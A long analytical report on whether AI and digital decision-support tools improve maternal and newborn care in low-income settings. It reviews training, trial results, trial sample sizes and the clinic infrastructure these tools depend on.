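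Practice cases should include both right and wrong outputs from the tool, because staff who see only wrong ones will learn to reject everything. Suppose the tool is right in 12 of 20 cases, raises a false alarm in four and misses an ill woman in four. A midwife who always agrees with it gets 12 right, and one who always disagrees gets eight. A midwife has therefore shown useful judgement only if she gets more than 12. The trainer should also count her mistakes on false alarms and on missed cases separately.

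The midwife could write down her own assessment before she sees the tool's. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, recommend designs that encourage independent reasoning first. Writing first also records what she would have done alone, which a supervisor can compare with her final decision. It will not prevent every mistake. The Kano workers drafted their plans first and still chose poorly among suggestions about tests. It also takes time, so it suits antenatal visits better than emergencies.

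### Does the training work?

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare. Thirty-five identified training as helpful, and some studies that trained people on a particular tool reported better diagnosis and more appropriate reliance on the tool, especially among novices. This is encouraging, but few of the 140 studies measured effects on patients.

The studies with the most detail on overrides did not test whether training makes clinicians better at overriding AI advice. The Pakistani trials had no untrained doctors for comparison, and the Kano researchers gave all the workers the same instructions. Penda introduced coaching alongside faster software and rankings, so the effect of coaching cannot be separated from theirs. None of the studies involved midwives using an offline tool. Practising on wrong outputs could plausibly make midwives better at overriding,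 but these studies do not show that it does.

Teachers have started to try such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used an application with a built-in chatbot. A health ministry could run a stronger test by randomly assigning clinics to either ordinary instruction on the tool or the same number of hours practising with correct and incorrect outputs. It could then compare how often each group dismissed true and false flags several months later, since a quiz on the last day of the course would measure only what staff remembered.

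Clinicians cannot detect some AI failures, however well they are trained. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Outside researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poorly it performed because they saw alerts one patient at a time. A well-trained midwife has the same limited view, so the programme still has to audit the tool across many patients.

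### New staff and fading skills

Training also has to be repeated, because staff leave. At a health post with one nurse and one community health worker, a single transfer removes half the people who know the tool. *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology* (Della Ripa, Santos and Walker, 2025) notes that staff turnover and rotation disrupted earlier efforts to bring ultrasound to midwives. New staff should practise before using the tool alone, and if practice cases are stored on the phone, they can start without waiting for a trainer. Everyone needs a shorter refresher when an update changes the model, because a new model can make different mistakes.

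Staff can also lose skills that they no longer use. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancer. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

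As Sánchez points out, the patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss of skill. Strong and colleagues found little other research on such loss. The result is a reason to watch for loss of skill among midwives, but it doesn't prove that it will happen.

At Penda, by contrast, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who did not. Clinicians apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But they knew the tool would check their notes, so this does not show how they would work without it.

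Della Ripa and colleagues asked 41 people, including midwives, doctors, researchers and funders, how AI ultrasound might affect antenatal care. Most were from African countries. They had not used the tool and responded to a description of a blind-sweep device. In a survey, 85% thought ordinary portable ultrasound would make health workers more confident in their decisions, and 70% thought the AI version would.

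The clearest warnings about over-reliance came from people other than practising midwives. A funder worried that midwives would lose the ability to find a baby's position by hand and have no alternative when the machine broke. An obstetrician complained that with such a device "I'm not even thinking". A nurse-educator asked how a midwife would confirm that the machine was right.

The midwives were often enthusiastic because they expected the device to allow faster scans for more women. Their worries were more about their relationship with patients. One expected women to ask how she could know the baby was well if they had not seen her look for its head. Another feared that less physical contact would leave less opportunity to explain. These concerns are also relevant to how much midwives rely on the tool, since a midwife who examines and talks to the woman is more likely to learn information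 the tool lacks.

The obstetrician suggested teaching conventional scanning before the AI version, so that midwives could interpret images themselves and check the tool. This would use up much of the training time that blind sweeps are meant to save. Midwives would need less training to feel the abdomen and write down the baby's position before every scan. This would keep a midwife's skill in use and let her compare her finding with the scan. If the two disagree, she can examine the woman again before deciding which to accept.

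### The Safe Delivery App

Programmes that want to teach midwives about AI could use an existing channel, such as the Safe Delivery App from the charity Maternity Foundation. The free app teaches birth care through animated videos, provides written procedures, action cards and drug lists, and works offline once downloaded. Tanzania Daily News (2026) reports that it has reached more than 618,000 health professionals worldwide.

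In November 2026 Tanzania launched its own version, with 17 modules adapted to national guidelines. Midwives who complete modules earn points towards the professional development they need to keep practising, which gives them a reason to finish the course and return for new material. The first release is in English, and a Swahili version will follow.

Maternity Foundation has also tested an offline chatbot for the app, which draws on answers its clinicians had approved. About 130 midwives and other health professionals in the Indian state of Punjab took part in the pilots. The World Economic Forum's *How AI can aid safer births in resource-limited environments* (2024) reports that 84% of 60 survey respondents said they always or mostly got the answers they needed. Like the Kano workers' satisfaction, this does not show whether the answers were right or whether midwives noticed errors.

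Knowing how to treat a haemorrhage helps a midwife recognise bad advice about one, so ordinary clinical teaching probably improves override decisions somewhat. Deciding when to doubt a flag is an additional skill. A short module with examples of correct and incorrect AI outputs could reach midwives through the same app and count towards the same points, but someone would first need to write it and test whether it changes what midwives do.

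## Have these tools improved care or survival in trials?

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers tested PIERS on the Move, the phone tool built on the miniPIERS score, in India, Pakistan and Mozambique. Von Dadelszen, Bhutta and colleagues pooled the three trials, which covered 69,330 pregnancies, in *The Community-Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP) cluster randomised trials* (2020). They found no significant difference in deaths and serious complications between areas with and without the tool.

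These were cluster trials, in which the researchers randomly assigned whole areas instead of individual women. Twenty-two areas received the programme and 22 continued with usual care. According to *Causes and circumstances of maternal death*, usual care was supposed to include blood pressure and urine tests at every antenatal visit. The trials therefore compared the programme with ordinary screening.

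In the programme areas, community health workers visited women at home, took their blood pressure and entered the findings in the app. The app could recommend giving methyldopa (a drug that lowers blood pressure), injecting magnesium sulphate or referring the woman to hospital. The programme also taught families about danger signs and how to prepare for the birth. Olomi and colleagues list the iPod Touch among the tool's devices. An iPod Touch cannot connect to a mobile network, so the advice did not depend on a phone signal.

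The main outcome, death or serious illness of the mother or baby, occurred in 24.4% of pregnancies in the programme areas and 21.9% in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.17 (uncertainty range 0.90 to 1.51), where a figure below 1 would favour the programme. The results are compatible with a small benefit or a sizeable harm, but not with the 20% reduction the researchers had planned to detect. There were 77 maternal deaths in the programme areas and 66 in the others, too few to show whether the tool affected the number of deaths.

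### Where the programme lost women

| Step in the programme areas | Number |
|---|---|
| Pregnancies enrolled | 36,008 |
| At least one visit with the app | 20,819 |
| Visits at least every four weeks | 11,095 |
| App advised referral | 1,255 |
| Woman accepted referral | 864 |
| Woman eligible for magnesium sulphate | 198 |
| Woman accepted magnesium sulphate | 133 |

The app reached only 58% of the women, and fewer than a third had visits as often as planned. Von Dadelszen and colleagues put acceptance of referral at 82%, but their counts, 864 of 1,255, give 69%. The figures may differ because some women had more than one referral.

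A 20% reduction would have meant preventing about 1,400 bad outcomes. Only 864 referrals were accepted, so even if each had prevented one, better advice from the app could not have achieved that reduction on its own.

Von Dadelszen and colleagues offer several explanations. The programme used existing community health workers so that governments could copy it, but there were too few of these workers. The app's referral rule relied on systolic pressure, but in 62% of the women with high blood pressure only the diastolic (lower) pressure was raised. The programme also did little to improve the hospitals, apart from a few training events that served both groups of women.

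The outcome measured may also have mattered, because it included newborn jaundice, skin infections and trouble feeding, which a tool for pre-eclampsia is unlikely to prevent. Earlier community programmes that reduced stillbirths and newborn deaths usually included care during labour or newborn care.

The researchers also report that 18.6% of women with eight or more app-guided visits had a bad outcome, compared with 27.2% of women with none. They conclude that programmes need enough workers to provide at least eight contacts.

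This comparison is weak evidence that the visits helped, because a stillbirth cuts a pregnancy short and leaves less time for visits. Stillbirths were most common among women with one to three visits, at 6.5%, compared with 4.7% among women with none and 2.1% among those with eight or more. If visits prevented stillbirths, women with a few visits should not have had a higher rate than women with none. The researchers adjusted for distance, education and how far along each woman was when she enrolled, but those adjustments do not correct for the shorter time in which women who had stillbirths could receive visits.

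### Eight deaths instead of 44 in Lilongwe

Stillbirths and early newborn deaths fell by 82% at the Area 25 health centre in Lilongwe, Malawi, after it introduced PeriWatch Vigilance, according to a 2026 article on allAfrica. The tool, made by PeriGen, analyses a continuous recording of the baby's heart rate and alerts staff to abnormal patterns.

The original source is a short research letter, *Can artificial intelligence-augmented fetal monitoring prevent intrapartum stillbirth and neonatal death* (Chiweza, Iwuh and colleagues, 2022), which compared the six months before the system arrived with the six months after.

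| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 3,843 | 4,083 |
| Stillbirths during labour | 15 | 1 |
| Early newborn deaths | 29 | 7 |
| Both combined | 44 (1.14%) | 8 (0.20%) |
| Caesareans | 403 (10.5%) | 514 (12.6%) |

The 82% reduction is the fall from 44 deaths to eight. Baylor College of Medicine's *AI used to reduce intrapartum stillbirths and early neonatal deaths in Malawi* gives the reduction as about 75% and does not explain the difference. Either way, the fall is too large to attribute to chance.

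The AI may not have caused the improvement in survival. Staff learned to recognise abnormal heart rates at the same time as they got the software, and the hospital introduced a procedure for passing alerts to senior doctors. Either change could have saved babies without the AI. The hospital also began using the system at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected staffing and which women came to the hospital.

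With only one earlier period for comparison, nobody can tell whether 44 deaths was typical. If the hospital had just had an unusually bad six months, deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Staff who expected the system to work might also have classified doubtful cases differently, for example by recording a stillbirth as having happened before labour. Chiweza and colleagues warn of bias from expectations and from differences between the women in the two periods.

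The system was available in only four of the nine labour rooms and in two antenatal rooms. Monitoring could explain the whole fall only if at least four-fifths of the expected deaths were among the women it covered. That is possible if staff put most of the high-risk women in those rooms, but the letter doesn't report results for monitored women separately.

If the system caused both the fall in deaths and the rise in caesareans, the hospital performed about two extra caesareans for each death prevented. That would be worthwhile where surgery is safe. Chiweza and colleagues say that any future trial should take place only in hospitals where surgery is adequately safe.

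Area 25 is also very different from a rural health post. It had obstetricians available day and night, and 95% of its caesareans took place within 30 minutes of the decision. The system was online. PeriGen provided the software remotely, and Texas Children's, an American hospital involved in the project, describes monitoring the mothers' data from overseas.

### The same idea in British and Irish hospitals

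*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) is an older and much more rigorous trial of a similar kind of software. It randomly assigned individual women at 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland. All of them had continuous monitoring, and half also had software to interpret the recording. The software was designed for labour wards in well-staffed hospitals, not for offline use on a phone.

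*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* describes a trial, with 46,042 women, of software that colour-coded abnormal patterns by severity and alerted staff. The software made no significant difference to deaths and serious illness among newborns, or to the children's development at age two.

One explanation is that the software looked for the same features as staff already did. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* compares such systems to a "second evaluator with similar instructions". This kind of second opinion adds little if the first reader is competent and a colleague is nearby.

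*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* raises the possibility that INFANT missed a real benefit. The same midwives and doctors cared for both groups of women, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at reading recordings in the group without them. They may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a study.

INFANT and the Malawian study may both be right. INFANT isolated the effect of the software, because every woman had a monitor. Area 25 introduced the software as part of a larger package, where continuous monitoring had been rare. The benefit in Malawi could have come from the monitors, the training or the quicker response of senior doctors. Chiweza and colleagues call for a trial comparing AI monitoring with ordinary continuous monitoring, with listening at intervals, or with both. Including both would help separate the software's effect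 from the monitor's.

### AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics

After the 2025 study of Penda Health's AI Consult, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without it. The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 enrolled patients.

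The tool needed a connection, and the trial excluded routine antenatal visits and patients who needed immediate emergency treatment. The trial therefore provides indirect evidence about maternity care, and almost none about women who arrive bleeding or having a seizure.

Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

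After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the direction of the result reversed. The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw percentages can mislead if failures are more common at some clinics whatever the clinician does, because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

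NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit.

A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But the panel judged care from the notes, as in the 2025 study, and clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. On more specific measures, the researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

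Incomplete use of the advice may be part of the reason. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. It may have judged them too harshly, since in the Kano study doctors who had examined a patient sometimes disagreed with doctors who had only read the notes.

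The trial may also have missed some benefits. A clinical officer told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Finding the defect early could matter a great deal to the boy but might not affect whether his treatment failed within 14 days.

### Why rare outcomes need very large trials

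Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which few tools are likely to achieve. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000.

The reason is that a trial learns mainly from the number of bad outcomes, not the number of patients. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

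n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the tool and p₂ is the risk with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

The table applies the formula to treatment failure and to maternal death, using the rate of 346 deaths per 100,000 live births in low-income countries.

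| Outcome and effect of the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 22,000 |
| Maternal deaths fall by half | 27,000 |
| Maternal deaths fall by a fifth | 204,000 |
| Maternal deaths fall by 8% | 1.4 million |

The last row is the most realistic for a pre-eclampsia tool. High blood pressure disorders cause about 16% of maternal deaths, so a tool that prevented half of those deaths would reduce total maternal deaths by only about 8%.

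These totals assume that researchers randomise each patient separately. Cluster trials need more, because women in the same area share hospitals, roads and health workers, and so tend to have similar outcomes. The multiplier is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of women in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. The researchers behind the PIERS on the Move trials expected ρ to be 0.006, which gives a multiplier of about 9. It turned out to be 0.059, which raises the multiplier to about 84. By this formula, the 61,988 pregnancies they followed up were worth only about 740 women randomised individually. The real loss was probably smaller, because the analysis adjusted for some of the differences between areas and women.

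Randomising individual women avoids this penalty, but a midwife who uses a tool for one woman may apply what she learned from it to the next, even if that woman is in the control group. The INFANT trial had this risk because it randomised individual women. The AI Consult trial randomised clinicians, which reduced the risk but did not remove it, because colleagues in the same clinic could still share what they had learned.

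Researchers can also make a trial smaller by combining several outcomes into one, which gives them more events to count. However, the combined outcome may then consist mostly of events the tool cannot change, as probably happened with PIERS on the Move. A trial of a blood pressure tool could instead count seizures and strokes, which are rarer but much more directly related to the tool's purpose.

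### What exists by December 2026

Of the large trials, SMARThealth Pregnancy is the closest to a finished result. Village health workers in India use a tablet app to screen women for anaemia, diabetes and high blood pressure during pregnancy and for a year after birth. The app sends high-risk cases to a doctor with a connected tablet at a primary health centre, so some parts of the programme need a network even if the screening advice does not.

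*A Mobile Clinical Decision Support System for High-Risk Pregnant Women* describes a pilot in four health centres in 2019 and 2020, which tested whether the programme was practical and acceptable. *A community-based intervention to improve screening, referral and follow-up of non-communicable diseases* describes the main trial, which randomises 30 health centres in two states. Its main aim is to reduce anaemia in the year after pregnancy by 9%. Anaemia is common enough for a trial of this size to measure, but a reduction would not show that the tool saves lives.

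Votruba, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) report in *Protocol for a process and implementation evaluation of the SMARThealth pregnancy* that recruitment ended in December 2023 and follow-up was due to end in April 2025. As of December 2026, the trial's main results do not appear to have been published.

No published trial of midwife-led AI ultrasound, or of a language model running on a phone, appears to have measured outcomes for mothers or babies either. The ultrasound studies described earlier measure accuracy or use, and the field test of EaseHealth lasted only five days.

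Evidence on simpler tools is also limited. Olomi and colleagues found 36 articles on phone and tablet tools for maternity care in sub-Saharan Africa, but only four randomised trials. They report that some tools improved pregnancy outcomes. mHealth for Safer Deliveries, the one tool to reach national scale, had supported visits to more than 320,000 pregnant women in Tanzania, but this figure does not show whether it improved survival.

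*Implementation Evaluation of a Digital Learning Health System Tool (Neotree)* (Lemma, 2026) describes a study of a newborn-care tool at 11 health facilities in Malawi, with results expected in late 2027. *New $100 Million Initiative To Halve Stillbirth Deaths* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and Wellcome Leap are each putting $50 million into a three-year phase to validate technologies for use at the point of care. That money could pay for the larger trials these tools need.

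### From a better decision to a better outcome

A flag can save a woman only if a health worker sees her, the tool recognises that she is ill, she reaches hospital and the hospital can treat her. The losses at each step multiply. Suppose hospital care prevents half of the serious complications among women with pre-eclampsia who arrive in time. With the 58% reach and 69% acceptance from the PIERS on the Move trials, and the 41% sensitivity of miniPIERS at its usual threshold, the share of complications prevented is

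0.58 × 0.41 × 0.69 × 0.5 = 8%

A tool with 100% sensitivity would raise this to 20%. The same tool would achieve about as much without better sensitivity if it reached every woman and every flagged woman went to hospital. The calculation is rough because the app also had other triggers for treatment and referral. Some of these women would also have reached hospital without the app, for example because the midwife would have referred them anyway, which reduces the benefit further.

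*Digital Health Interventions in Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care Services* (Shartyanie, Hanifa and Khan, 2025) reviewed 33 studies from 18 countries, many of them about training apps rather than decision support. Health workers' practice generally improved, but the effects on mothers and babies varied. The most common obstacle was a shortage of drugs, skilled staff or ambulances.

Programmes that improve care directly can do better than these tools. Delaryd (2026) reports in *Fler barn överlever med bättre förlossningsvård i Afrika* that better childbirth care in four African countries reduced stillbirths and newborn deaths by 22%. A decision tool might add to such a gain, but to test this, a trial would have to give the better care to both groups of hospitals and the tool to only one.

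## What must a clinic and its referral network have first?

Suppose a woman who is 33 weeks pregnant comes to a rural clinic with severe pre-eclampsia. Even if the clinic's tool would flag her correctly, the midwife still has to measure her blood pressure with a working cuff, test her urine and enter the results before the woman leaves. The woman then needs an injection of magnesium sulphate and a vehicle to take her to a hospital that can treat her when she arrives.

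The most detailed evidence on these steps comes from two projects that gave clinics checklists on tablets or laptops. The tools were rule-based, not AI, but a neural network would depend on the same blood pressure cuffs and ambulances.

The mIRA project developed a tablet tool for antenatal care in Nepal and India. In *A Novel Approach to Assessing the Potential of Electronic Decision Support Systems*, Karmacharya, Das and colleagues describe a six-month test in 2022 at 19 primary-care facilities in mostly rural Nepalese districts. Ten used the mIRA tool, which covers high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia, and nine used a similar tool from WHO. A second project, QUALMAT, put a laptop with guidance on antenatal care and childbirth in six clinics in each of Ghana, Tanzania and Burkina Faso for about two years.

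### The cuff and the urine strip

In Nepal, 41% of the facilities had no urine protein test before the tools arrived. Karmacharya and colleagues also watched 72 antenatal visits, some before and some after, and gave each visit one point for each of four checks: blood pressure, urine, blood sugar and haemoglobin. The average score rose from 1.11 to 1.56, which could be due to chance.

Subtracting the three tests from these averages implies that staff measured blood pressure in about 93% of visits before the tools arrived and 94% after. They tested urine in 8% of visits before and 24% after.

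A shortage of tests explains only part of this. Staff usually did the tests at the first visit and repeated them only if a result was abnormal or a doctor asked, partly because some facilities charged women for them. Pre-eclampsia usually develops in the second half of pregnancy, so a normal result at 12 weeks does little to rule it out at 33 weeks. The tools prompted staff to repeat tests, and in five cases the researchers saw a prompt lead to a test that staff had missed at an earlier visit. Blood sugar testing, for which the project had supplied meters and strips, showed the clearest gain of the three, rising from 3% to 21% of visits.

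QUALMAT's designers made only the patient's identity compulsory because they feared that more required fields would frustrate people new to computers. Mensah, Sukums and colleagues (2015) point out in *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support system on workflow* that software may miss a problem if staff skip the measurement that would reveal it. A tool for pre-eclampsia should probably also require a blood pressure entry, with "no working cuff" as one of the permitted answers. The district would then also learn which clinics need a new cuff.

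### Time to enter data before she leaves

Staff used the tools very unevenly. The Nepalese figures compare tablet entries with the paper register for the same dates. *Implementation of an electronic clinical decision support system for maternal care* (Sukums) provides the figures for Ghana and Tanzania, and *Opportunities and obstacles using a clinical decision support system for maternal care* (Zakane, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2017) provides those for Burkina Faso.

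| Tool and country | Antenatal care managed or recorded with the tool | Deliveries managed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| mIRA, Nepal | 37% of women (29 of 79) | – |
| WHO tool, Nepal | 81% of women (43 of 53) | – |
| QUALMAT, Tanzania | 71% of women | 83% |
| QUALMAT, Ghana | 59% of women | 67% |
| QUALMAT, Burkina Faso | 24% of visits | – |

These figures overstate how often the tools could have influenced a decision. In Nepal, midwives often photographed a woman's antenatal card or made notes on paper, then filled in the tablet at the end of the day or later. A flag for severe pre-eclampsia would appear after the woman had gone home. Radovich (2024), in *Complex reality, implementation and measurement*, found that use during consultations in Nepal fell over time because staff saw the tool mainly as a way to keep records. Some QUALMAT staff in Tanzania also used their tool to store data.

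Asking staff is a poor way to find out how much they use a tool. In Burkina Faso, five of 11 health workers said they used the laptop more than once a week, but only one had used it that week. In Nepal, 98% of antenatal staff saw potential value in the tools, but that figure doesn't measure use.

Midwives in Nepal had practical reasons for filling in the tablet after the visit. Most women came between 10 am and 1 pm, and one midwife said that a full visit with the tool took an hour. Staff were more likely to complete it during the visit when one person could examine the woman while another typed. But most health posts saw fewer than 40 antenatal visits a year, too few for staff to become quick with the tool. The project formally trained only one person per facility, and at one site nobody used the tool while she was on leave.

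Staff still had to complete the government's paper cards and registers, so using the tool meant extra work, because they had to enter the same information twice. Health workers in Burkina Faso said an antenatal visit took 30 to 40 minutes with the laptop and 15 to 20 without it. The six clinics there had 10,304 antenatal visits in 2013, or about 33 a week each. If staff had used the laptop at every visit, each clinic would have needed an extra 8 to 11 hours of work a week.

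Mensah and colleagues timed visits in Ghana and Tanzania and concluded that the tool did not make them significantly longer. The Tanzanian averages support this, since visits lengthened by about ten minutes at clinics both with and without the laptop. In Ghana, visits lengthened by 12 minutes with the laptop and by four without it. The researchers' statistical model estimated a difference of only half a minute in Ghana, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. Radovich found little change in workload in Nepal, but staff there often left the tool closed, which limited the work it could add.

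### What changed in the consultation

The best QUALMAT result was in Ghana, where the share of examined women who also had their medical history taken rose from 58% to 95%. *Cost-effectiveness of an electronic clinical decision support system* (Saronga, Duysburgh and colleagues, 2017) compared quality at the six Tanzanian clinics before and after the intervention. Scores rose from 0.88 to 0.92 out of 1 for antenatal care and from 0.64 to 0.79 for childbirth care. With so few clinics, either change could be due to chance.

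In Nepal, staff responded correctly to none of the seven women with danger symptoms before the tools arrived, and to all five women with such symptoms afterwards. The numbers are tiny, but a pre-eclampsia tool needs to produce this kind of change.

Other parts of the Nepalese consultations got worse. Staff and women discussed an average of 1.8 symptoms per visit, down from 3.1, and staff named fewer danger signs that should bring a woman back. Some staff ticked the counselling sections as complete without giving the advice. One midwife said that staff covered danger signs at the first visit and afterwards recorded "no symptoms" without going through them again.

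This habit is dangerous with any tool that calculates risk from symptoms. If a midwife records a headache as absent because she did not ask about it, the software will process that entry as a real finding. It may then fail to flag the woman, and a supervisor who checks the record later will see what looks like a complete and reassuring consultation.

### Magnesium sulphate, a vehicle and a hospital

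A midwife who sees the flag in time can start treatment only if she has in-date magnesium sulphate, syringes, and the training and authority to give the first dose. Saronga and colleagues describe an irregular supply of essential drugs in rural Tanzania and poor basic emergency care at the QUALMAT clinics, but do not say how often magnesium sulphate ran out. A district can use its own stock cards to count the days each clinic had none in the past three months. The tool should also have current stock data, so that it does not recommend an injection the clinic cannot give.

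Next she needs transport. Mensah and colleagues report that the referral hospitals were 30 to 45 km from the Ghanaian clinics and 50 to 100 km from the Tanzanian ones. At 40 km an hour, the longest journey takes two and a half hours after a vehicle arrives. One clinic in Burkina Faso was hard to reach by car or ambulance for two to three months of each rainy season. A woman who might have a seizure on the road also needs someone with her who can treat it, but if the clinic's only midwife goes, nobody is left there to deliver babies.

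The hospital must have a bed, more magnesium sulphate, drugs to lower blood pressure, and someone who can deliver the baby, by caesarean if necessary. Blood should be available too. The clinic needs a phone number that somebody answers at night, and an agreed second hospital in case the first one has no surgeon.

QUALMAT's researchers chose Lindi district in Tanzania because emergency obstetric care was available there, and picked clinics that met national standards for equipment and staffing. The Nepalese project supplied SIM cards, tablets and glucose tests. The disappointing results therefore came from clinics that had some of the necessary conditions in place, and an average clinic may do worse.

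The Nepalese study also suggests that some clinics need a tool less than others. Midwives there often sent complicated cases to a doctor without following the software's advice, and most of the facilities that had a doctor were close to a larger centre. When a doctor is nearby, referring the woman may be quicker and safer than using the software.

### Ultrasound in Kenya and Sierra Leone

*Routine antenatal ultrasound by nurse-midwives in rural Kenya* (Hanson, Nyaga and colleagues, 2025) studied a project called Mimba Yangu ("my pregnancy") at 28 primary-care facilities in Kilifi County. Fourteen received a portable scanner and trained nurse-midwives to do ordinary scans, which radiologists checked remotely. The project used no AI and depended on a connection. To take part, a facility needed at least two nurse-midwives, electricity 24 hours a day and a 3G or 4G signal, so the study shows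 what nurse-midwives can do in rural clinics that are already well equipped.

The nurse-midwives scanned 2,799 women in nine months. In exit interviews, the share of women who had had a scan during their pregnancy rose from 19.2% to 50.4% at the ultrasound sites and from 16.1% to 24.1% at the others. The increase was 23 percentage points larger at the ultrasound sites, a large effect for a service that had depended almost entirely on doctors. But the researchers did not assign facilities at random, and they measured scans, attendance and satisfaction rather than referrals or health. The share of women with at least four antenatal visits also rose more at the ultrasound sites, but that difference could be due to chance.

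Some nurse-midwives ran short of gel even while the project was running, and one said that the paper rolls for protecting women's clothes came only once. Staff replaced them with serviettes or with gauze, which is expensive.

The AI pilot in Sierra Leone required less of its operators. In *Evaluating the Usability and Practicality of AI-Enabled Smartphone-based Obstetric Ultrasound*, Sesay and colleagues analysed 2,315 sweep protocols that 81 health workers carried out at seven facilities in Tonkolili district between October 2020 and March 2023. They found that 83.8% were good enough for AI or a remote expert to interpret, but only 59% of the health workers reached the researchers' target of 80% usable scans.

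Tutorial videos made the largest reported difference, multiplying the odds of a usable scan by 14 (uncertainty range 6 to 31). If half of a health worker's scans were usable without the videos, multiplying the odds by 14 would raise that share to 93%. The workers who watched the videos may also have been more careful, so the videos may not explain the whole difference. Workers probably had little practice, since they averaged 29 scans each over two and a half years.

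Health workers took to the device easily and women received it well. The barriers were poor infrastructure, interrupted supplies, a lack of full guidelines and a shortage of funds. Sesay and colleagues also call for staff to connect scan findings better with the rest of a woman's care. A scan that shows a badly placed placenta helps her only if somebody arranges for her to give birth where surgeons can operate.

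A larger programme placed 1,000 of Butterfly's handheld probes in Kenya and South Africa. To judge such a programme, a ministry would need to know how many probes staff still use each month and what happens to women whose scans show a problem. The number of probes delivered is not enough, because equipment can go unused. The Nepalese facilities all received tablets, but many visits went ahead without them.

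### Fitting the tool to the country

A midwife who reads English well may still have to ask about "disturbed vision" in the woman's own language, and two midwives may ask in different ways. In the earlier miniPIERS example, recording no chest pain or breathlessness halved the predicted risk. Developers should therefore write and test the spoken questions in each local language, as well as the on-screen labels.

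The tool must also calculate dates correctly in the local calendar. Before its developers fixed the problem, the WHO tool miscalculated dates in the Nepali calendar, which frustrated midwives and made them trust it less. Such an error could also produce the wrong gestational age and make any advice based on it wrong.

The tool also has to match how staff work under national guidelines. Nepal was moving from four recommended antenatal visits to eight, but some facilities had not heard about the change, so some staff found the prompts for extra visits impractical. In Burkina Faso, staff started the labour chart when the cervix had opened to 4 cm, but the laptop's version always started at zero, and they went back to paper. The WHO tool has a setting for what each facility can offer, such as ultrasound, and a similar setting could cover urine strips and magnesium sulphate.

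Health ministries have to give a tool practical support as well as approval. Officials in Nepal were positive at meetings but gave little practical help. Midwives prioritized the paper records because they saw these as lasting government work and the tablet as a short research project. The tablet did not send its data to DHIS2, the software Nepal's government uses for health reporting, so it saved them no work on their monthly reports. Staff said a link would have reduced their workload and made them use the tool more. Until a ministry accepts electronic records in place of paper ones, staff will likely have to keep entering the same data twice.

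mIRA's Indian trial involved the government earlier. *A cluster randomized controlled trial of an electronic decision-support system*, its protocol, says that state and district health officials and health workers in Telangana helped to design the tool. According to Tundra Space's *A Cluster-randomized Trial of an mHealth Integrated Model*, a copy of the trial's registration, the trial began in July 2024 with a target of 1,320 women and was due to finish in September 2026. No results appear to have come out by December 2026. In Zambia, Gazzetta and colleagues include a member of the health ministry, which may help the AI ultrasound programme there to outlast its research funding.

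### Costs, and the end of donor money

Saronga and colleagues put the cost of QUALMAT in Tanzania at $27,886 per health centre over two years, or $43 for each antenatal visit or birth that staff entered. About 91% of this was fixed cost, mostly for software, training and project staff, which leaves about $4 per entry in variable costs. A ministry that adopted existing software in hundreds of clinics would pay much less per entry than the pilot did, but it would still have to train new staff as others left. In Burkina Faso, only 12 of the 25 people who first used the tool were still at their clinics two years later.

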